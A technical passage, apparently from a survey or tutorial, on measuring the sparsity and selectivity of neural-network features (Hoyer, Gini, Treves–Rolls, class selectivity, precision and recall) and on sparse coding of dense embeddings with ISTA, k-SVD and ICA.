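The Hoyer index fails only Cloning. No index can satisfy both Cloning and Robin Hood if it gives the top score of 1 to every feature with a single active input. Such an index would give both (0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 2) a score of 1. Moving 1 from the largest entry in the second list to one of the zeros gives (0, 0, 1, 1), which must score below 1 to satisfy Robin Hood. But that list is also a clone of (0, 1), so Cloning requires a score of 1. The Vinje–Gallant index fails Cloning for the same reason.

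The Gini index avoids the contradiction because its maximum value depends on the number of inputs. *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* (Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues, 2015) scales the index differently, and that version also fails Cloning.

The Gini index isn't the only measure that meets all six criteria, however. Hurley and Rickard didn't include Treves–Rolls among their 15 measures, but $1 - a$ meets them too. It increases with the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. A Robin Hood transfer lowers the standard deviation and keeps the mean, a rising tide raises the mean and keeps the standard deviation, scaling preserves their ratio, and cloning changes neither. The remaining two criteria follow from the two theorems. This is consistent with the work of Pastor and colleagues, who describe a family of measures that pass Cloning. The family includes $-\sqrt{a}$, which ranks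 features exactly as $1 - a$ does. The Vinje–Gallant index therefore fails Cloning only because it divides $1 - a$ by $1 - 1/N$.

Hurley and Rickard also list the ratio $L_2/L_1$ as failing Rising Tide, which seems to be a mistake. For a fixed number of inputs, this ratio ranks features exactly as the Hoyer index does, and they prove that Hoyer passes. For example, adding 0.5 to each value in (1, 3, 5) lowers the ratio from 0.66 to 0.64. The mistake matters a little because researchers use this ratio on language models. Saphra and Lopez (2019), in *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models*, applied it to the activations for each input word and found that more frequent words had more concentrated activations. The ratio fails Cloning and Babies, but neither failure affected their comparisons between words, because the number of units was fixed.

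Density and kurtosis do worse. Density fails Robin Hood, because it is 0.75 for both (0, 1, 3, 5) and (0, 2, 3, 4), and it also fails Rising Tide and Bill Gates. Hurley and Rickard's kurtosis, which doesn't subtract the mean, can rise when Robin Hood requires it to fall, as when (0.3, 1, 2) becomes (0.31, 0.99, 2). Excess kurtosis as defined above fails Rising Tide, since adding a constant doesn't change it. It can also fail Babies, because if a feature is active on nearly every input, adding an input on which it is zero makes zeros less unusual and lowers the kurtosis.

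Hoyer's failure to satisfy Cloning matters when samples are small and differ in size. Cloning our ten-input example lowers its Hoyer score from 0.74 to 0.65 and its Vinje–Gallant score from 0.84 to 0.79. With 10,000 inputs, cloning lowers Hoyer by less than 0.3%, so Cloning gives little reason to prefer Gini for features measured on the same large sample. *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* (2016) argues that Cloning isn't crucial, and Hurley and Rickard themselves call it arguable for some applications.

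### Measuring the features of a real embedding

The worked examples had no negative values, but the coordinates of a dense embedding are usually positive on some inputs and negative on others. The positive and negative values cancel in the sum that Treves–Rolls uses. If a coordinate's mean is exactly zero, $a$ is 0 and the Vinje–Gallant index is slightly above 1, however the activations are distributed.

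One solution is to take absolute values, as Hoyer's definition does. *Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia on Ensemble Patterns of Ca2+ Activity* (Goltstein, Montijn and Pennartz, 2015) does the same for neurons whose measured responses can fall below zero, using Willmore and Tolhurst's version of Treves–Rolls. But taking absolute values counts a strongly negative value as a strong response, so a direction that is strongly positive on contracts and strongly negative on recipes has a high value on both.

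The alternative is to split each direction into a positive feature and a negative feature, setting the other side to zero in each case. This keeps contracts and recipes apart, but it also makes everything look sparser. For a coordinate that follows a bell curve around zero, with many inputs, the two methods give:

| Treatment | Density | Vinje–Gallant | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 1 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
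| Positive side only | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

Comparing a dense embedding scored the first way with a sparse code scored the second way would therefore be unfair to the dense embedding. These figures are also a useful baseline. An ordinary bell-shaped coordinate has a Gini index of 0.41 without any true zeros, so a score of 0.41 alone does not show that a feature is even moderately sparse.

The next step is to decide whether to subtract the mean. This makes sense for coordinates with no natural zero, because otherwise an arbitrary constant affects the score. It is a bad idea for activations that do have a natural zero. In our example, subtracting the mean turns the seven zeros into −0.8 and lowers the Hoyer index of the absolute values from 0.74 to 0.29.

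Density also needs an activity threshold. A threshold of exactly zero is risky when there is noise, and Hurley and Rickard object that with any other threshold, the result depends heavily on the value chosen. Wienisch and Murthy (2016), in *Population imaging at subcellular resolution supports specific and local inhibition*, had this problem with cells in the olfactory bulb. They classified a cell as responding if its fluorescence rose by more than 5%, but weak responses overlapped so much with noise that the threshold missed some of them. They could still estimate the total number of responses by measuring the noise separately and subtracting its distribution. The same approach could work for embeddings if we have inputs that shouldn't activate the feature, but finding them requires some idea of what the feature responds to.

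Thresholds applied earlier in the processing can affect the other indices too. In the mouse recordings described above, calcium imaging gave higher lifetime sparseness than electrodes did. Part of the difference came from the software that detects events in the imaging signal, and lowering its threshold for a valid event made the difference smaller.

A thresholded count can point to the opposite conclusion from an index computed from the full activations. Reilly and colleagues played 519 mouse calls and synthetic copies of them to mice, and recorded from 46 neurons. The median neuron's Vinje–Gallant score was slightly higher for the natural calls (0.43 against 0.40), which indicates sparser responses. But the median number of calls that produced more than half of a neuron's maximum response was also higher for the natural calls (17 against 10), which indicates less sparse responses. With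 the threshold at a quarter of the maximum, the medians were 79 and 81, which were not significantly different. It seems safest to report density at several thresholds, along with at least one index that doesn't need a threshold.

The choice of inputs can matter more than the choice of index. If we add 90 inputs on which our example feature is zero, its density falls from 0.3 to 0.03, and its scores rise to 0.99 for Vinje–Gallant, 0.94 for Hoyer and 0.98 for Gini, although the feature hasn't changed. Any index that meets the Babies criterion behaves this way, so switching to another such index won't help. A fair comparison between features therefore needs the same inputs for both, and it helps to state whether an input is a token, a sentence or a document.

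### Sampling error for rare features

Suppose we test a feature on a million tokens and it is active on 10 of them. The estimated density is 1 in 100,000, with a relative standard error of about 32% ($1/\sqrt{10}$) even if the activations are independent. If the active values are equal, the Vinje–Gallant score is about 0.99999, and a 32% error in the density would change only the sixth decimal place, so the score looks precise even though the density is quite uncertain. Reporting the number of active inputs with each score makes this uncertainty visible.

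Activations on neighbouring tokens usually aren't independent. For example, a feature that responds to legal language may be active many times in one contract. Resampling whole documents with replacement, recomputing the index each time, and reporting the spread gives a better estimate of the error. If all 10 activations came from a single document, about 37% of the resamples would omit that document and contain no activations, which is a clear sign that the sample is too small to say much about the feature.

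A feature that is never active in the sample needs separate treatment. All the indices except density involve dividing zero by zero, so software may return an error or an arbitrary number. The measured density is zero, but the true density may be higher. If a feature is inactive on $N$ independent inputs, the 95% upper limit on its density is about $3/N$, or 3 in a million for a million inputs.

Kurtosis also tends to be lower in small samples. In Lehky and colleagues' monkey recordings, the mean kurtosis across neurons for striped patterns was 2.24 for a population of 66 neurons and −0.72 for populations of 10, and the difference nearly disappeared when they matched the population sizes. The excess kurtosis of $N$ values also can't exceed $N^2/(N-1) - 6$, or roughly $N - 5$. *Sparse and Specific Coding during Information Transmission* uses kurtosis to measure how selectively cultured brain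 cells respond to stimulation at 22 sites. Even a perfectly selective response could score only about 17 there, whereas a feature tested on a million tokens could score nearly a million.

### Scales that run the other way

Some papers use the name "lifetime sparseness" for an index that equals 1 when the response is uniform. Wienisch and Murthy's index is close to 1 when all odours activate a cell about equally, and close to 0 when only a few do. The original Treves–Rolls index, $a$, is also higher for more uniform responses. *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus* reports $1 - a$ instead, so that higher means sparser.

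Papers can use the same index name for different formulas. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* calls $1 - a$ the Vinje and Gallant measure, omitting the division by $1 - 1/N$. Goltstein and colleagues also omit this division, so a perfectly selective neuron scores 0.875 with their eight directions of movement. A paper's verbal description can also contradict its formula. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* describes lifetime sparseness as the proportion of stimuli for which a unit is active, but its formula increases as that proportion decreases.

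A quick way to check an implementation is to run it on two lists of ten activations, one with a single 1 and nine zeros, and the other with ten 1s. The normalised Vinje–Gallant index gives 1 for the first list and 0 for the second, $1 - a$ gives 0.9 and 0, and the original Treves–Rolls index gives 0.1 and 1.

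## Finding out what a sparse feature is selective for

A sparsity index measures how narrowly a feature responds, but not what it responds to. To find that out, researchers usually label the inputs with concepts, such as topics or languages, and compare the labels with the feature's activations.

Suppose we have 10,000 texts, 100 on each of 100 topics, and half the texts on each topic are in English. Three features each have an activation of 1 on some texts and 0 on the rest. The law feature is active on all 100 texts about law, the mixed feature on 50 texts about law and 50 about cooking, and the English feature on all 5,000 English texts.

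### Precision and recall

A feature's *precision* ($P$) for a concept is the share of inputs activating the feature that have the concept. Its *recall* ($R$) is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the feature. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high.

| Feature | Density | Concept tested | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
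| Law | 1% | law | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 1% | law | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| English | 50% | law | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| English | 50% | in English | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The law and mixed features have the same score on every sparsity index, as features A and D do in the eight-document table, but precision for law is 1 for the law feature and 0.5 for the mixed feature. The English feature is 50 times as dense as either, yet it is as coherent as the law feature, because a two-word description predicts it perfectly. Dense features also occur in sparse autoencoders, whose hidden units are called latents. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) defines dense latents as those active on more than 10% of inputs and argues against dismissing them as defects.

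Law texts make up 1% of the corpus, so a feature unrelated to law would have a precision of 0.01 for it. The English feature's precision for law is also 0.01, which indicates no preference for law texts. Precision needs to be compared with how common the concept is in the corpus.

We have to fix the list of concepts before we look at the activations. If any combination of topics counts as a concept, every feature has a precision of 1 for something. The mixed feature, for example, has a precision of 1 for "law or cooking".

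Precision can also be misleading without recall, because a feature that is active on one law text and nothing else has a precision of 1 for law. Gale and colleagues studied a unit in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Of the 60 images that activated it most strongly, 59 were of Monarch butterflies. That is a precision of 0.98, above the 0.75 that earlier researchers had required to call a unit an object detector. But the collection contained 1,241 Monarchs, so recall for those top 60 images was only 5%, and 72 of the Monarchs didn't activate the unit at all. Lowering the activation threshold includes more Monarchs but adds far more other images. At the threshold that best separated Monarchs from other images, about 99% of the images above it were not Monarchs.

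Recall is harder to measure when nobody has labelled the concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, instead give a language model 15 texts that activate a latent and ask it to write ten more like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. They tested latents from a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Among 1,347 latents whose activations were easy to predict from a description, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. Poor imitations don't seem to explain the low sensitivity. People compared texts with a latent's activating examples without knowing where the texts came from. They rated 79% of the texts that didn't activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, against 83% of the texts that did.

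In this sample, a latent's sensitivity was almost uncorrelated with how often it was active (correlation −0.06). The result doesn't cover the rarest latents, because Tian and colleagues excluded any for which they couldn't find 15 activating texts in 2 million tokens.

### The class selectivity index

Precision and recall need a threshold for "active", whereas class means use the full activations. A feature's class-conditional mean is its average activation over all inputs in one class. The class selectivity index, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted from neuroscience, compares the highest class mean with the mean over all the other classes:

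$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

If no activation is negative, the index is 0 when every class has the same mean and 1 when only one class activates the feature. With topics as the classes, the law feature scores 1. The mixed feature has a mean of 0.5 on law texts and about 0.005 on the other 9,900 texts, so it scores 0.98. The 50 cooking texts barely lower the index, because it averages them with texts on 98 topics that never activate the feature.

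Very sparse features can score well by accident. Imagine a feature that is active on five texts about five unrelated topics. The mean for whichever topic we pick as the highest is 0.01, and the mean for the remaining texts is 4/9,900, or 0.0004. The index is 0.92, which is also what the Monarch butterfly unit scored. For comparison:

| Feature | Active texts | Class selectivity index | Best precision for a topic | Recall for that topic | Label entropy |
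|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 100 on law | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed | 50 on law, 50 on cooking | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Accidental | 5 on different topics | 0.92 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 1.61 |
| English | 5,000 on all topics | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 4.61 |

The index therefore partly measures narrowness, so a correlation between sparsity and this index would be weak evidence that sparse features are coherent. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, give a more extreme example, a unit that responds to ten images of cats and nothing else. Its index is 1, but they give its precision as 0.11. They calculate precision over the 1,000 highest activations because their test set has 1,000 cats. The ten cats take the first ten places, and the other 990 go to images tied at zero, which include cats only at the base rate of one in ten. If we counted only the active images, precision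 would be 1, and the unit's failure to respond to most cats would appear as a recall of 0.01.

In practice, the measures give very different results. Gale and colleagues found that 1,487 of 2,239 units in one late layer of AlexNet had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 on their 60 strongest images. The measures can also give different preferred classes for the same unit. For one unit, the image with the highest activation showed a flat-coated retriever, and people saw dogs in synthetic images designed to activate it, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor".

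The English feature scores 0 because the classes are topics. If we relabel the texts as English or not English, it scores 1. A low index can therefore mean either that a feature isn't selective for any concept or that the labels don't include the concept it responds to.

*Label entropy*, in the last column of the table, measures how evenly a feature's activation is spread over the classes. If class $c$ accounts for a share $p_c$ of the total activation, the entropy is $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$. Label entropy separates the law feature from the mixed feature better than the class selectivity index does. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) computes it for a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 latents, trained on the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For each latent, the paper uses only the images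 that activated it most.

Lim and colleagues found direct evidence against the idea that rare features are selective for a class. Many latents that were active rarely and weakly had high label entropy, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. They found more interpretable latents in a cluster that was active often and strongly. Some interpretable latents also had high entropy, because they responded to a visual style shared by images from many classes. These observations come from looking through examples, not from a systematic count, so we can't tell from them how common each kind is.

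### When the labels are the problem

The precision and recall of a feature with continuous activations depend on the threshold, so one solution is to try several thresholds. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) counts a feature as active when it exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum, and finds the feature with the highest F1 score for each concept. The average of these best scores is called coverage. Because coverage is averaged over concepts rather than features, a sparse autoencoder could have excellent coverage even if most of its latents meant nothing.

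The concepts in that work are 768 facts about a chess position, one for each combination of 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, such as whether there is a white queen on a particular square. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) uses the same kind of label for models trained on records of chess and Othello games. A program can compute these labels exactly, so false positives are not caused by labeling errors.

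Most labels are less reliable. Proteins are a popular test case because biologists have annotated many of them, but the annotations are incomplete. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) trained classifiers to detect helices, a common structural element, from the embeddings of the protein-folding model Boltz-1. Their F1 score was 0.41 against a curated database and 0.85 against labels computed from predicted protein structures. According to the structural labels, 90% of the apparent false positives were helices missing from the database. These classifiers read the whole embedding, but missing labels would lower the measured precision of a single feature in the same way.

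Labels can also be coarser than the feature. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the protein language model ESM-2, which has an embedding for each amino acid in a protein. One latent was active on exactly two positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain they tested. Its precision was 1, but its recall was only 0.011, because the label covers all of the hundreds of amino acids in each domain. Simon and Zou therefore count recall per domain, which raises it to 1. This seems reasonable for testing whether the latent detects the domain. It would overstate how well the latent shows where the domain begins and ends, since one active position in each domain is enough for a recall of 1.

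With this adjustment, up to 2,548 latents in a layer matched a known concept with an F1 score above 0.5, compared with at most 46 of the model's neurons. The latents covered 143 concepts, and the neurons covered 15. New sparse autoencoders trained on a copy of the model with shuffled weights had no latents that matched the database's concepts, though hundreds still matched individual types of amino acid. A match with a simple concept, such as an amino acid type, is therefore much weaker evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned.

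Sometimes a latent detects a broader concept than the label it is matched to. Simon and Zou describe three latents that all matched one family of barrel-shaped proteins, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The two with lower scores also responded to other barrel-shaped proteins, so they were probably good detectors of a more general concept.

The opposite mistake is to choose a label that is too specific, which is easy when the test set contains few alternatives. In *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), some latents had a perfect F1 score for one of ten classes. One of these classes was the tench, a kind of fish. No other class in the set was a fish, so a latent that responded to all fish would have scored just as well.

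Testing a feature against a long list of concepts also raises the risk that one will match by chance. *RumiFold* (2026), which tests the latents of a protein model against 9,276 concepts, addresses this with a rule that uses proteins held out from the search and compares the results with those for an untrained dictionary. The rule labels 13.7% of latents, compared with 1.1% for the untrained dictionary. The paper describes the scores as lower bounds because some annotations are missing, and notes that the labels are descriptions, not causal tests.

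### Response maps in a model of mouse vision

When inputs vary along a few known dimensions, we can average a feature's activation for each combination of values and map the results. Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, made such maps for POYO+, a network that uses recordings from a mouse's visual cortex to predict what the mouse is seeing. The stimuli were striped patterns that drifted in one of eight directions at one of five temporal frequencies, giving 40 combinations.

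POYO+ represents each moment as an embedding of 64 numbers just before its output layer. Freeman and colleagues trained a TopK sparse autoencoder to reconstruct this embedding from 192 latents. Inserting the autoencoder into the network reduced accuracy on direction and frequency from about 45% to a little over 40%. The median latent responded in 40% of the conditions, compared with 90% for the median original unit. Freeman and colleagues conclude that the sparsity constraint makes the latents interpretable, and write that keeping only the largest activations "ensures highly selective embeddings".

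This goes from sparse to selective very quickly. A share of 0.4 is 16 conditions out of 40, which isn't especially narrow. We also can't tell from the share which 16 they are. They might be two frequencies in all eight directions, which would be easy to describe, or 16 combinations with nothing in common. We can check this in the maps, and the best example in the paper is a group of 14 latents whose average map is concentrated on one direction, 270 degrees. That is good evidence of coherence for those 14, but the median covers all the latents and measures only narrowness.

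Some of the difference from the original units probably comes from the limit on active latents and from how the maps are computed. Freeman and colleagues' best version keeps 20 of the 192 latents active at a time, so the average latent is active at most about 10% of the time, while the original units have no such limit. The maps also use absolute values, so an original unit that is strongly positive for one direction and strongly negative for another counts as responding to both. The paper doesn't report maps for an untrained sparse autoencoder with the same limit, which would show how much of the narrowing comes from the limit alone.

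A more basic problem is that the maps are based on what POYO+ predicted, not on what the mouse saw. Each trial counts towards a condition according to the probability the network gave that condition. The network was wrong more often than it was right, although the final maps use only trials on which it was fairly confident. The latents also feed almost directly into the output layer, so a latent that pushes the output towards 270 degrees will tend to have a map centred on 270 degrees, even when the stripes were drifting in another direction. It seems more accurate to say that the maps show which predictions a latent is associated with than to call them receptive fields, as the paper does.

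Freeman and colleagues also *ablated* the latents, setting them to zero and measuring what changed. Across 12 separately trained sparse autoencoders, removing the latents tuned to 0 degrees substantially reduced accuracy for 0 degrees and had little effect on the other directions. Some drop was expected, since they chose latents associated with that answer, and they don't report the effect of removing the same number of random latents. But if the chosen latents had carried information about every direction, accuracy should have fallen for the other directions too.

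A second ablation removed latents associated with one type of neuron, SST cells. The accuracy of identifying SST cells fell from 0.73 to 0.56, with no significant effect on another type, VIP cells. POYO+ never learned to predict cell type. Freeman and colleagues trained a separate classifier to read it from the latents, and used classifiers of the same kind to choose which latents to remove. So the result shows which latents carry information about cell type, but not that POYO+ uses that information. They say SST accuracy didn't collapse completely because some latents carry information about both types.

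### Do selective units matter to a network?

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues also used ablation to challenge the importance of selective units. They trained image classifiers, computed each unit's class selectivity index, and measured how much the network's performance dropped when they set that unit to zero. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and the drop in performance was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to reduce performance less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

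Removing one unit at a time can underestimate its importance. If a network has two identical law features, removing either may do no harm, even if it couldn't manage without both. Ablation also can't show whether the network needed selective units while it was learning. Leavitt and Morcos avoided both problems by changing how selective the units became during training. They added the average class selectivity index to the quantity that training minimises:

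$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{mean } SI$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 image classes, an $\alpha$ of −1 lowered the mean index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. With an $\alpha$ of −3, the mean index was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they could reduce the index by a factor of about 20 while losing only 2 percentage points of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value they tried, and an $\alpha$ of 5 lowered it to about 25% on Tiny ImageNet. They concluded that class selectivity in individual units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

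The penalty may have just moved selectivity from individual units to other directions in the embedding space. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by searching for the rotation of the axes that maximized the selectivity index. The highest index they found also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. This rules out the possibility that the penalty simply rotated selectivity onto other axes in most of the network. But a rotation has only as many directions as there are units, all at right angles, so the search could have missed selective directions stored in superposition.

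Other studies qualify this conclusion. Leavitt and Morcos cite an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues, where removing class-selective units reduced accuracy for particular classes, but gains on other classes hid the loss in the overall score. They also cite Amjad and colleagues, who confirmed the results for single units but, when they removed units in groups, found signs that selectivity was beneficial.

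Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, tracked class selectivity in a larger network, ResNet-50, as it trained on ImageNet (*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, 2023). Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training data, then fell over the next few passes in all but the last group of layers. A strong penalty on selectivity in the early and middle layers impaired the network if it applied from the start, but had little effect if it began after the first pass. So selective units seem to help a network start learning, even if many of them are dispensable later. They aren't strictly indispensable at the start either, because networks slowly recovered when the researchers lifted the penalty after the first few passes. Throughout training, removing selective units from the last group of layers did more damage than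 removing random ones.

These experiments all test whether selective units matter to a network, not whether people can interpret them. If the next layer gave the law feature a weight of zero, ablating the feature would change nothing, but "about law" would still predict its activations perfectly. The mixed feature could be vital to the network and still be just as hard to describe.

The experiments also leave open whether networks need other kinds of readable units, because the index covers only the classes that the network was trained to recognise. A unit that responds to fur or to vertical edges may have a low index and still be easy to describe. Morcos and colleagues note that they didn't measure selectivity for such features. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study by Ukita in which removing units that were highly selective for orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones. The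 experiments didn't test sparse units in particular either. When Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selectivity strongly enough to reduce accuracy, most units were still active on at least 80% of the images.

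## Turning a dense embedding into a sparse code

The coordinates of a dense embedding are poor features to measure because they depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Sparse coding replaces them with directions chosen so that only a few are needed to represent each embedding. These directions sometimes match individual concepts and sometimes combinations of concepts that happen to occur together.

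### Why the coordinates can be arbitrary

Rotating an embedding space changes the coordinates of the vectors but none of the distances between them. If the matrix $Q$ performs the rotation, then $Q^\top Q = I$, so the dot product of two rotated vectors is

$$(Qx)\cdot(Qy) = x^\top Q^\top Q\,y = x \cdot y .$$

Lengths and distances can be computed from dot products, so they stay the same too. Word2vec's predictions and training loss also stay the same if we rotate its target-word and context-word vectors together, because its classifier uses only the dot products between the two sets.

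Much the same is true inside a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its layers all read from and add to one running embedding per token, called the residual stream. *ARO* (2026) describes how to rotate this stream without changing the network's output, by applying the same rotation to every weight matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. But *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that some networks multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor, which ties the computation to particular axes. It also notes that some axes become special in practice, and attributes this to Adam, a popular training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately.

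*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) tests whether the choice of axes affects training, using a small matrix-fitting task started from the same point in original and rotated coordinates. The rotation changed the matrix fitted by plain gradient descent only by rounding error, but it changed the one fitted by Adam by about a third of its size. On average, Adam recovered the target equally well with and without the rotation. So the axes can affect training, but that is no reason to expect them to match concepts.

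### Choosing axes by sparsity

The vector (1, 0) has an L2 norm of 1 and an L1 norm of 1. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which still has an L2 norm of 1 but an L1 norm of 1.41. At an angle $\theta$ to the first axis, the L1 norm is $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$, which is smallest when the vector lies on an axis. If all our embeddings lie on two perpendicular lines, we can find those lines by rotating the axes until the total L1 norm is smallest. This fixes the axes except for their order and signs.

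The method works only if the embeddings are more concentrated along some directions than others. If they are spread evenly around a unit circle, their average L1 norm is about 1.27 whichever axes we choose. Similarly, no measure of sparsity can pick out axes in a Gaussian cloud with the same spread in every direction.

The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that the loss for principal component analysis depends only on the subspace that the chosen directions span, so rotating the directions within that subspace doesn't change the loss. The components are usually ordered by variance, which picks out specific axes but without regard to their sparsity.

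Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose activations are statistically independent. One version searches for the directions with the highest kurtosis. Suppose each concept is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, and its strength follows a bell curve when it is active. A direction that responds to one concept then has an excess kurtosis of 27, compared with 13.5 for an equal mixture of two concepts and 2.7 for an equal mixture of ten. Mixing lowers kurtosis because it makes activations more bell-shaped, so maximizing kurtosis undoes the mixing.

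ICA finds interpretable axes in word embeddings. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023), the words *dishes*, *meat* and *noodles* all have high values on one of 300 axes, while *ferrari* has high values on two, whose top words are *cars* and *italian*. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) reports that ICA axes score higher than principal components on a test of whether an axis's top words belong together. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes a related method by Park and colleagues, who rotate word embeddings until each row or column has only a few large values. Rotation loses no information, so it does not reduce accuracy.

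But a rotation of a 300-dimensional space gives only 300 axes. If a network stores more than 300 concepts in superposition, no rotation can give each concept its own axis.

### The sparse coding objective and algorithm

Sparse coding allows more directions than dimensions. It looks for a dictionary $D$, whose columns $d_1, \dots, d_m$ are directions, and a code $z_i$ for each embedding $x_i$, which lists how much of each direction to add. The usual objective is

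$$\min_{D,\,z}\; \sum_i \Big( \|x_i - Dz_i\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z_i\|_1 \Big), \qquad \|d_j\|_2 \le 1 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty on the code, weighted by $\lambda$. We have to limit the length of each direction because otherwise we could halve the penalty by doubling every direction and halving every coefficient.

Penalising the L1 norm rather than the number of nonzero coefficients makes the problem convex when the dictionary is fixed, so an algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Finding the code with the fewest nonzero coefficients is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

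The classic algorithm for finding the code is iterative shrinkage-thresholding (ISTA). Each iteration takes a step that reduces the reconstruction error, then moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount:

$$z \leftarrow S_{\eta\lambda}\big(z + 2\eta D^\top(x - Dz)\big), \qquad S_\alpha(u) = \mathrm{sign}(u)\max(|u| - \alpha,\, 0).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $S_\alpha$ is called soft thresholding. It sets any coefficient smaller than the threshold to exactly zero, which makes the codes sparse.

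As an example, take the embedding (1, 1) and the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), with $\lambda = 0.2$, $\eta = 0.25$ and a code that starts at zero. The first iteration goes as follows:

| Direction | Dot product with (1, 1) | After the step | After thresholding by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

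All three directions are active, and together they rebuild the embedding as (0.91, 0.91). Each later step adds about 0.043 to each of the first two coefficients and 0.060 to the third, and then the threshold subtracts 0.05 from all three. The first two therefore shrink, reaching zero on the 63rd iteration, while the third grows and settles at 1.31. The final reconstruction is (0.93, 0.93), which is slightly too small because the penalty shrinks every coefficient it doesn't remove.

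*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) describes a faster version that adds momentum, as well as networks that learn to predict the code directly. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is one such network. In *Beyond $\ell_1$ sparse coding in V1* (2023), three alternatives to the L1 penalty gave sparser codes for images at the same reconstruction error.

To learn the dictionary as well, we alternate between two steps:

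1. Keep the dictionary fixed and solve for the codes.
2. Keep the codes fixed and adjust the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error, shortening any direction that has become longer than 1.

Each step is a convex problem, but the joint problem is not, so the result can depend on the starting dictionary. The textbook cites proofs that such methods reach the correct dictionary if they start close enough to it.

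The k-SVD algorithm drops the penalty and allows at most $k$ nonzero coefficients in each code. It also alternates, but it updates the dictionary one direction at a time. For each direction, it takes the embeddings that use it, subtracts what the other directions contribute, and uses a singular value decomposition to find the direction and coefficients that best fit the remainder. For (1, 1), it would have to use the third direction if $k = 1$, but could use either the third direction or the first two if $k = 2$, since both give zero error.

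Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, used k-SVD to turn sentence embeddings of 500 numbers into codes over 2,000 directions. They scored each direction by how similar its top ten sentences were in meaning, with scores closer to zero indicating more similar sentences:

| | Image captions | Film dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Dense embedding | −3.00 | −1.85 |
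| k-SVD, 100 active | −3.08 | −1.99 |
| k-SVD, 15 active | −2.86 | −1.88 |

Random pairs of sentences scored −3.12 for captions and −2.06 for dialogue. The sparser codes were more coherent on both captions and dialogue, but k-SVD beat the original coordinates only on captions. A network trained with the limit of 15 built in did better on dialogue, at −1.76.

### When the cheapest direction is a compound

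In the worked example, the algorithm dropped (1, 0) and (0, 1), although together they rebuild (1, 1) perfectly. Using both, each with a coefficient of 1, gives an L1 norm of 2. Using (0.71, 0.71) alone gives an L1 norm of 1.41, so the penalty favours this compound direction.

Whether this is right depends on what the directions represent. If the first two are "female" and "monarch", the compound is "queen", a concept people have a word for. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a less desirable example, a "red triangle" feature in place of separate features for "red" and "triangle". This would be a mistake if most triangles in the data happened to be red. But the vectors and the losses are the same in both examples, so the objective can't distinguish between them.

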